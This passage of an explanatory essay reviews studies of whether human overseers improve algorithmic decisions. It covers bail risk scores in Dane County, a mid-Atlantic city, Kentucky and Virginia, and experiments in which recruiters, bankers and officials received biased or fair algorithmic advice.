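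Randomisation solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 bail cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scored each defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or a new violent crime. A further formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without payment. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation in each case.

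For example, suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, 80 of whom would behave well if released. The judge releases 60 of those 80 without the recommendation and 65 with it, so she is needlessly strict with 20 people in one half and 15 in the other, a difference of five. The researchers can't observe how many defendants would behave well. But because the cases were divided at random, they can expect the number to be about the same in both halves, and the difference is five whatever the number is. They can also count the released defendants who misbehaved, so they can tell whether the recommendation changed the judge's overall error rate without knowing the rate itself.

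The trial never let the algorithm decide alone. The outcome is missing for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower bounds on the error rates. They still found that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring bail from people who did not need it. Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to her accuracy. A study that compared only her decisions with and without the recommendation would therefore not have shown that having a judge reduced errors on those two outcomes.

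Welfare claims are easier to study than detention decisions in one respect. A careful investigator can often establish from payslips and a tenancy agreement whether a claimant was entitled to housing benefit last month, but not what a detained man would have done if released. Somebody still has to investigate the claims, however, and an agency that reviews only the refusals people appeal learns nothing about the claimants who gave up.

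### When there is no agreed right answer

Fairness raises a different difficulty, because people can know every fact about a set of decisions and still disagree about whether they were fair. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example from Langer and co-authors. A company sells software for choosing interview candidates and promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the seller's standard. The employer may reasonably conclude from the same numbers that nothing is wrong, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

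Researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can judge whether a recruiter who approves the list has missed an error or correctly accepted a fair result, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. That choice can determine the study's result. Critics of COMPAS, the American risk score, objected that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black offenders than for white ones. Lippert-Rasmussen reports in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that some people replied that fairness requires only calibration, which means roughly that a given score implies the same probability of reoffending in every group. A judge who overrode scores to even out the wrong predictions could satisfy the critics but fail the calibration test.

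Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a recruiter who has to protect candidates' fundamental rights is not bound by the seller's 80% rule and must consider EU non-discrimination law instead. Courts applying that law have relied less on statistics than on context and their own intuition. For court proceedings, Laux and Ruschemeier say the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure. A study can measure how often judges predict reoffending correctly, but there is no independent list of correct sentences to compare theirs with.

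A disparity in error rates does not by itself establish a legal violation. Maria's final error rates were 2% for group A and 9% for group B, a difference that needs explaining. If the groups are defined by ethnicity, a court would want to know what caused the difference and whether the agency could justify it. If they are people who applied in March and people who applied in April, discrimination law probably does not apply, although every wrongful refusal is still wrong. Equal rates do not prove compliance either, because an official who refuses one woman because of her ethnicity has discriminated against her even if the overall rates are equal. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

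Researchers can still study fairness, as long as they state their standard before seeing the results and report whether another reasonable standard would change the conclusion. For Maria, that would mean publishing both the gap and the ratio.

### Which designs can show what?

These designs run roughly from the most to the least informative about the effect of oversight in practice.

1. In a randomised field trial, chance decides how an institution handles each real case, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from the cases themselves. Ideally the trial includes all three arrangements. Where the law forbids the algorithm to decide alone, researchers may have to estimate that arrangement's results, as in Dane County.
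2. In a natural experiment, researchers take advantage of something they did not control, such as a new law, a tool that reaches some offices before others, or a court that assigns cases almost at random to strict and lenient judges. The decisions are real, but the researchers have to argue that nothing else explains the difference.
3. In a vignette experiment, participants decide invented or adapted cases. Researchers can plant errors, so they know which outputs were wrong, and they can test all three arrangements cheaply. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used an experiment to test how people respond to discriminatory recommendations. But participants may decide differently in a real office.
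4. In an audit, an independent examiner looks again at a sample of finished cases. This can reveal errors that the overseer missed. If the agency has also kept the algorithm's original outputs, and the examiner can establish the right answers, an audit can measure the effect of oversight on real cases and deserves a higher place on this list. It usually cannot show how the same staff would have decided without the algorithm.
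5. Override statistics record how often overseers depart from the output. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, especially if the software is known to make many mistakes, and figures from live systems are often the only ones available. But they do not show whether an override corrected an error or created one, so they could not distinguish Maria from Tom.

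## Do overseers correct discriminatory recommendations in experiments?

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one of the Act's assumptions, that human oversight prevents discrimination. It asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to choose between job or loan applicants. Some received advice from an algorithm that took gender and nationality into account, and they followed it as readily as others followed an algorithm that ignored both. The researchers concluded that human oversight does not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and at greater length in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

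### How the Commission's experiment worked

The applicants were real people. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and managed 61 on average. In the other, they decided how much they would return to the lender from a loan of 100 points that had grown to 300. They could return any amount, including nothing, and chose 108 on average.

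The researchers used the results to train algorithms that predicted who would add quickly or repay generously. The "fair" versions considered age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" versions also considered gender and nationality, and they graded men well above women and Germans slightly above Italians.

Fairness here meant only that the algorithm did not use the applicant's gender or nationality. The team had first tried reweighting the training data, but could not get this to protect both attributes at the same time, so it left both out. This reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from 91% to 85% in hiring. It also did not guarantee equal results, because the fair versions still used income, which can differ between men and women.

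The 1,411 professionals took part that summer, 460 without an algorithm, 474 with the fair one and 477 with the generic one. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the two applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Recruiters earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. Applicants received a bonus only if somebody chose them.

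The researchers told the people using the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a separate grade for each applicant's gender and nationality. Companies that buy recruitment software would rarely get such a clear warning.

### What the professionals chose

Without an algorithm, the professionals slightly favoured women, even though 51% of them had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. Other things being equal, a woman paired with a man had about a 54% chance of selection. German professionals tended to choose Germans over Italians.

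The conference paper reports that the generic algorithm turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and also led to discrimination against Italians. The full report makes a weaker claim about gender. In its main analysis, the generic algorithm reduced women's advantage, and the reversal appeared among male professionals. The grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices. The evidence on nationality is firmer, since the grades for nationality shifted choices towards Germans.

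The fair algorithm removed most of the bias in favour of women but did not change German professionals' preference for Germans. It gave no grade for nationality, so the professionals could apply their own views on it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the economist T. A. Khan's suggestion that a fair algorithm could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would do work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and the employer hires a woman only if she is better by at least 2. With an accurate algorithm, he learns that the difference is 1 and hires the man. Without it he has to guess, and if he guesses 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he hires the woman. Better information would let him apply his prejudice more consistently. The researchers found no sign of this effect in their experiment. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either algorithm as without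 one.

That result also complicates the paper's claim that people followed the generic algorithm more often when it matched their own preferences. A recruiter who prefers men will often agree with an algorithm that favours men, even if he never looks at its advice. To show selective adherence, researchers have to find that advice changes people's choices more when it matches their preferences. The full report has some evidence of this, because the generic algorithm shifted men's choices towards men more than it shifted women's. The report contradicts itself on nationality, with the larger change among Italian professionals in one passage and among Germans in another.

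### Did the professionals distrust the algorithm?

When the algorithm gave one applicant a much better overall grade than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would follow the fair algorithm more often than the generic one, but they found no difference.

Overseers in this experiment were as likely to follow advice from an unfair system as from a fair one, but they mostly followed neither. The Commission has presented this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were equally likely to follow either system. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw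 only the 2025 version could easily conclude that recruiters usually accepted the system's recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because people would have earned more by following the algorithm's recommendations.

| Task and algorithm | Average result of the applicants people chose | Average result of the applicants the algorithm recommended |
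|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 correct sums |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 correct sums |

The researchers trained and tested the algorithms on the same 528 people, so some of the algorithms' advantage might disappear with new applicants.

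The other difficulty is that the professionals seem to have been close to guessing, with or without advice. Those who had no algorithm chose applicants who did an average of 59.1 sums or repaid an average of 109.1 points, which was not significantly better than picking at random. The characteristics on the screen, and how they compared with the professional's own, explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices. People who choose almost at random will reject a lot of advice even if they have no objection to algorithms. The professionals did not realise how badly they were doing, and on average described themselves as fairly confident.

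The warning also had little effect on how people saw the software. Those who used the generic algorithm rated it as no less fair than others rated the fair one, although the researchers had told them how it worked and had screened out people who failed questions about the experiment. How much people said they relied on the algorithm was also unrelated to how often they followed it.

### Was the review better than no review?

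Even if oversight did not prevent discrimination, it may have reduced it. According to its introduction, the full report compares the overseen decisions with the generic algorithm's own, but the results include figures for the algorithm alone only on points repaid and sums completed, not on how many women or Italians it would have chosen.

The low rate of adherence nevertheless suggests an answer. Suppose a man and a woman compete for each of 100 jobs, and the algorithm recommends the man for 80 of them. If it decides alone, women get 20 jobs. Now suppose a recruiter follows 55% of its recommendations for men and 55% of its recommendations for women. She gives women 36 of the 80 jobs that the algorithm would have given to men and 11 of the other 20, for a total of 47.

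The figure of 80 is invented, and real recruiters might override recommendations of women more often than recommendations of men. But they would have had to do so much more often for their decisions to be as unequal as the algorithm's. Overseen decisions were very probably less discriminatory than the generic algorithm alone would have been, and more discriminatory towards Italians than decisions people made without the algorithm. On these figures, the statement that oversight does not prevent discrimination is true in that some discrimination remained, but misleading if it is taken to mean that the overseers made no difference.

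This hardly counts as protection, however, because the professionals rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice. In signal detection terms, they showed no sensitivity. Choosing at random would have treated men and women even more equally, but it would not have given candidates a fair assessment. The professionals' failure to distinguish fair from discriminatory advice also did harm when the algorithm was fair, because it left room for the preference for Germans.

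### "A bank is there to make money"

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven later joined group workshops. The participants generally liked using AI to process data but were reluctant to let it judge people. They thought they were better than AI at assessing an applicant's circumstances, and several wanted information the experiment had left out, such as a CV or a borrower's marital status. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

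They also distinguished their own view of fairness from their employer's interests, and put those interests first. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant asked whether he should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI.

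A sample of thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But the attitudes suggest that the experiment may understate how far people would follow a biased algorithm at work, where the employer has chosen the software and expects staff to use it. Gaudeul and colleagues argue that Green's alternative, institutional oversight, could also fail if the institution's unwritten rules are biased.

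### When people follow the bias

A more recent American experiment found almost the opposite pattern of adherence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 high- and low-status occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. The researchers set the systems' racial preferences to approximate estimates of the bias in real ones.

Each participant saw a job description and five candidates. Two were white men, and two were men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose, according to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Names and membership of affinity groups indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers controlled the quality of the CVs. Participants made 1,526 screening decisions in total.

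People who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. People with a moderately biased AI followed its preference, whichever group it favored. With a severely biased AI, people chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Their decisions were only slightly less biased than the AI's recommendations.

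Adding the algorithm therefore created a racial disparity that people had not shown when they decided alone. Human review removed only a little of the disparity that the algorithm would have produced by itself. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said that people were willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious. On these figures, most people did not resist even severe bias, either because it was not obvious enough to them or because they did not find it objectionable enough.

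Wilson and colleagues found that, in some circumstances, biased recommendations influenced people even when they considered the recommendations low in quality or unimportant. Together with the Joint Research Centre's finding about self-reported reliance, this gives employers good reason not to treat a recruiter's assurance that she makes up her own mind as evidence that she does. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which the researchers wrote about the study for Brookings, argues that policies calling for a human in the loop do not address this kind of influence.

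In an earlier hiring study, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng and colleagues (2022) gave participants short biographies and asked them to pick candidates who belonged to a particular occupation. Some participants had help from one of three systems: a simple word-counting model, a neural network, or a system that guessed at random. The better systems made people more accurate. Some of the systems reduced gender bias in the joint decisions, while others increased it. These text classifiers are much older technology than the language models that Wilson's team set out to imitate, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a more accurate combination of person and system is also a fairer one.

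Human reviewers sometimes make a biased system's recommendations fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 for gender fairness, compared with 0.791 after recruiters had reviewed them.

### Do officials prefer advice that fits their beliefs?

Unlike the participants in most hiring experiments, public officials apply rules and answer to the public. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and selective adherence in public-sector decisions. Participants received a prediction of how teachers would perform, then made a hypothetical decision about the teachers' employment. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert and, in the later experiments, whether it agreed with an ethnic stereotype.

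They found no automation bias in any of the three experiments. When other information cast doubt on the prediction, people were no more inclined to accept it from an algorithm than from an expert. This adds to the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which had no human adviser and so could not show whether people were rejecting algorithms in particular or advice in general.

In the second experiment, members of the public did show selective adherence. They were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority than about one from the majority. This effect of the stereotype was just as strong when the prediction came from an expert, so it apparently did not depend on the source of the advice.

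The third experiment repeated the test on civil servants and did not find the effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a national scandal had made officials alert to the danger. Shortly before the experiment, the Netherlands had learned that its authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact. Nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal, so we can't tell whether it changed them or whether they had always differed from the public. If the scandal was responsible, their alertness may fade as people forget it. It therefore remains possible that some caseworkers scrutinise migrants' claims more harshly, although this experiment did not find that civil servants did so.

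Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations more when they matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

An officer need not be prejudiced to feel more certain when a second source agrees. That can be sensible if the officer already has good reasons for the decision, and the experiment tested agreement with professional intuition, not with racial stereotypes. The researchers concluded that officers who don't follow software blindly may catch its mistakes, but that if they accept only what they already believed, a fair system has little chance of correcting a biased officer.

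### Equal scores, unequal use

The experiments so far mostly test whether people pass on the bias in a recommendation. Before Green wrote his critique of oversight policies, he and Yiling Chen studied bias that instead arises from how people use a score.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited members of the public online and had them predict how likely criminal defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Only some participants saw a risk score. Those who did still made worse predictions than the score alone, and were poor at judging their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led people to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

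Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both get a score somewhat higher than a judge had expected. If she raises her estimate a lot for the Black defendant and only a little for the white one, her decisions will differ by race even though the scores did not. An audit of the software would miss this disparity.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports experiments in which participants made decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, because detention deprives a defendant of freedom and a loan programme exists partly to help people who might struggle to borrow elsewhere.

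Risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also changed how they weighed predicted risk in their decisions. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention. In the loan cases, they became more cautious and approved less aid. An official could thus make better forecasts but decisions that serve the law's purposes less well, without anyone having voted for the change or perhaps even noticed it.

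These participants were laypeople, and judges deciding real cases may behave differently. The Dane County trial found no significant change in a real judge's accuracy, but the recommendation may still have changed how much weight she gave to risk.

### Why do the results differ?

Adherence was 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and 90% in the one by Wilson's team, a large difference even allowing for the teams' different measures. The Joint Research Centre warned people about the bias, while Wilson's team left them to discover it. The warning cannot explain the low adherence in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because people who received it followed their algorithm just as often as those who had the fair one.

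Warning overseers that a system discriminates helps only if they object to discrimination. When the Joint Research Centre asked its participants whether it was acceptable to choose an applicant by gender, the average answer was close to "no, rarely", a weaker objection than "never". Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jussupow and co-authors in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system. The Dutch civil servants, who were tested after a discrimination scandal, may also have known what to look for and objected to it.

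The candidates also differed between the two studies. In the Joint Research Centre's pairs, one applicant might have more education and the other a better interview score, which gave recruiters their own reasons to disagree with the algorithm. Wilson's team matched the qualified candidates closely. When two people are equally suitable, accepting the AI's choice seems harmless, and no single choice of a white candidate over a Black one can be shown to be wrong. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone counts many choices, which a recruiter looking at five CVs cannot do. Real shortlists often contain candidates who are hard to separate, and overseers may be least able to correct discrimination in those cases.

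The effect of algorithmic advice also depends on whether people are already biased. Wilson's participants treated the groups equally without advice, so a biased algorithm could only make their decisions worse, and a neutral one had no bias to correct. Good advice can help more when evaluators start out biased. Two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, suggest that AI can help close a gender gap in hiring, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about the candidates.

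The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little money at stake. Recruiters who ignored the generic algorithm gave up about 84 cents on average, and bankers about 43 cents. This small incentive favoured discrimination, since the generic algorithm picked better performers than the fair one and nobody lost money for treating women or Italians unfairly. An employer could strengthen the incentive to discriminate by rewarding speed and agreement with the software, or weaken it by checking its recruiters' decisions for disparities.

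Responsibility may have a similar effect. A 2024 study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, perhaps because they see it as an authority that bears the blame. The professionals in Italy and Germany did not have to justify their choices to a manager or to the applicants they rejected.

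## What happened when judges could override risk scores?

Experiments with laypeople and volunteers don't show how judges use algorithms when a real person's freedom is at stake. American courts have used risk scores for years to help decide whom to release before trial, and judges can override the recommendations. Two large studies of these overrides seem to contradict each other. In one, most judges did worse than the algorithm, and in the other the judge did better.

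### How a score reaches the judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decide whether to detain or release defendants after an arrest. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A points system calculates both, mainly from age, criminal record and current charges. The highest score for a new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain, in about 16% of cases. All other defendants are recommended for release, with or without regular check-ins. The report also contains information that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's race, address and any signs of mental illness.

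The judge usually decides before the hearing, based on this report. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions.

A defendant at this stage has not been convicted and is presumed innocent. Detention rests on a prediction about what he might do. One defendant described by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Angelova and colleagues use estimates that put the cost of detention at roughly $30,000 per person in lost earnings and government benefits. Equal treatment is also at stake, because a judge may override more readily for one racial group than another, and because bail that one defendant can pay will keep a poorer one in jail.

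### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared decisions before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, and by more among those the tool classed as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson also found that the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly, presumably because many of those released without bail would previously have paid it.

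Her comparison measures the combined effect of introducing the score and the law that required it. The increase faded, which suggests that judges increasingly overrode recommendations to release. The comparison cannot show whether the people kept in jail by those overrides were dangerous.

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined judges' overrides in Kentucky. Judges disregarded recommendations to release moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black than if he was white. Criminal Legal News reports this finding but credits it to Stevenson. The finding doesn't show whether the overrides were mistaken, and whether the racial difference was discriminatory depends on how similar the defendants were in other respects. Green and Chen found a similar difference among laypeople.

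Albright later studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Among cases that could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This isolates the effect of the recommendation, not of the override. Albright's explanation is that judges can deflect blame for a mistake, since if a released defendant commits a crime, they can point out that the algorithm recommended release. If so, a judge might release more people without learning anything new about them.

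In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Their later study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tends to score as high-risk.

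The Virginia study mainly measures the effect of introducing the score, but its finding about young defendants also shows which scores judges discounted. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less blameworthy. That leniency would look like a mistake in a study that measured only reoffending. Bail decisions are easier to study in this respect, at least in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there tells judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

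### Testing the override itself

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in that city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. To find out whether these overrides made decisions more accurate, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

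1. They calculated what share of defendants the judge released, say 80%, and how many of those people then missed court or were arrested again.
2. They ranked defendants by risk score and worked out whom the algorithm would have released if it had also released 80%, starting with the lowest scores.
3. They compared the misconduct rates of the two groups.

A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but agrees with its ranking gets the same result as the algorithm. She does worse only if she picks the wrong people.

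The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained. The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges roughly at random within a shift. In any group of defendants, such as everyone below a certain score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

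Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime.

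Out of 100 typical defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested again. The estimates imply that releasing all 100 would have raised that total to about 15. The 17 people in jail would therefore have added only one or two cases of misconduct, so they were no riskier than the people released, and possibly less risky. The estimate for releasing everyone depends on the extended line and could be off by a couple of people in either direction. Even so, detaining most of the 17 probably took away their liberty without preventing a missed court date or a new arrest.

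The study measures the effect of oversight, but it cannot show whether judges would have done better or worse without the scores, because every judge in it saw them.

### Which judges did better?

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify every good judge reliably, but Angelova and colleagues could compare a group that was likely to be more skilled with the rest.

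The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so override rates could not have been used to identify the better ones. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict skill either. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups used the algorithm's information in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The better judges more often attached conditions that addressed a defendant's circumstances. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the less skilled judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction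 and financial resources, and the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic information, particularly race.

They also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant amount, less than one point, for white defendants. The less skilled judges accounted for the drop, and detaining more people did not detectably reduce misconduct among those they released.

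Public scrutiny did not make judges more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct barely changed. An agency that judged oversight by agreement with the algorithm would have thought these judges were improving.

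About a third of the 62 judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so this city did not have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment, although most defendants had a judge who provided neither.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was the first analysis of the randomised trial in Wisconsin. It found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved, and little effect on existing racial differences in the decisions.

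Ben-Michael and colleagues later counted how often the judge and the algorithm disagreed. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, she released 195 people without bail when it recommended bail, and required bail from 89 when it recommended release without bail. When she did see the recommendation, she agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often. Her decisions shifted toward bail in some cases and toward release in others, and the share of people who had to post bail stayed at about 25%.

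Researchers can also use these disagreements to assess an algorithm that never decided a case. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose that 175 of the 195 people the judge released behaved well and 20 did not. The PSA would have made 175 errors in those cases, compared with her 20. Nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved without bail, but even if all of them would have behaved well, she would have made 109 errors in total, still fewer than the PSA's 175. The figure of 175 is invented, but the researchers reasoned in the same way and used the randomisation to narrow the range of possible results further.

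The PSA was especially prone to requiring bail unnecessarily for non-white defendants. For them, the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge on both new crime and new violent crime, even though race is not one of its inputs. The judge therefore protected non-white defendants from some unnecessary bail that the algorithm alone would have imposed. For white defendants, the comparison was less clear on some outcomes. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy for either group. These results do not show that she treated the two groups equally.

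The size of the judge's advantage depends on how bad needless bail is compared with releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date. For new violent crime, the judge is preferable even if needless bail counts only 0.35 times as much as a crime she failed to anticipate. For missed court dates, the evidence is weaker, because her advantage is statistically clear only if needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The researchers tried weights for needless bail from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the algorithm.

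They also gave the same information about each defendant to Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer systems have since overtaken. It would also have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only the same information about each defendant.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Judges overrode their algorithms about equally often in both places.

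| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| What varied by chance | Which judge heard the case | Whether the judge saw the recommendation |
| Harsh recommendations overridden | 54% | 48% |
| Lenient recommendations overridden | 12% | 11% |
| How strict the algorithm alone would be | As strict as each judge | As strict as its own recommendations |
| Result | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm | The judge did better than the algorithm, most clearly on violent crime |

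Much of the disagreement may come from how each study treats strictness. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so its harshness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as the judge did. If Ben-Michael and colleagues had done the same, the PSA might have looked better, because it would have required bail only from the people it ranked as riskiest.

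Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things. The mid-Atlantic study compares how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. The Dane County study estimates what would have happened if the court had applied the recommendations without a judge, which is closer to what a defendant would want to know. An algorithm that ranks defendants well can still recommend jail for too many of them if somebody sets the threshold too low. A judge who ranks them less well may then protect their liberty by ignoring the recommendations.

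The studies also define mistakes differently. In the Wisconsin study, requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well counts as an error even if he pays and goes home, whereas Angelova and colleagues count that person as released. The tool in their city was a local one, tested on local defendants and updated several times, while the PSA is a general tool whose scores Dane County converted into recommendations with a separate formula.

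Both results could also be true of judges in general. If one in ten judges beats the algorithm, as in the mid-Atlantic study, the judge in the Dane County trial may be one of them. The trial compared the same judge with and without the recommendation, so it is better evidence about what the recommendation adds, while the mid-Atlantic study is better evidence about how much judges vary. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the trial and describe their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

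### What survives if re-arrest is the measure?

Both studies assess decisions by whether the defendant missed court or was arrested again. But arrests depend partly on policing, and someone who lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour than someone who lives elsewhere. A judge who knows this and gives less weight to that person's earlier arrests may release more people who are arrested again, and so will look less accurate. Counting only violent crime probably reduces this problem, but does not remove it.

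This weakens the finding about racial disparities in the mid-Atlantic city, because comparing equally risky defendants depends on measuring risk accurately. It also casts some doubt on the Dane County result for non-white defendants, though correcting for it would probably favour the judge. If the police were too quick to arrest these defendants, some of them had done nothing wrong, both among those she seemed right to require bail from and among those she seemed wrong to release.

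The finding that judges reacted to other people's crimes is firmer because it comes directly from their release decisions. A stranger's arrest made judges less likely to release non-white defendants, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment or with deciding each case on its facts. The racial difference in Kentucky's overrides doesn't depend on re-arrest data either, though it does depend on how comparable the defendants were. Both findings are evidence that a judge's power to override risk scores can itself lead to unequal treatment.

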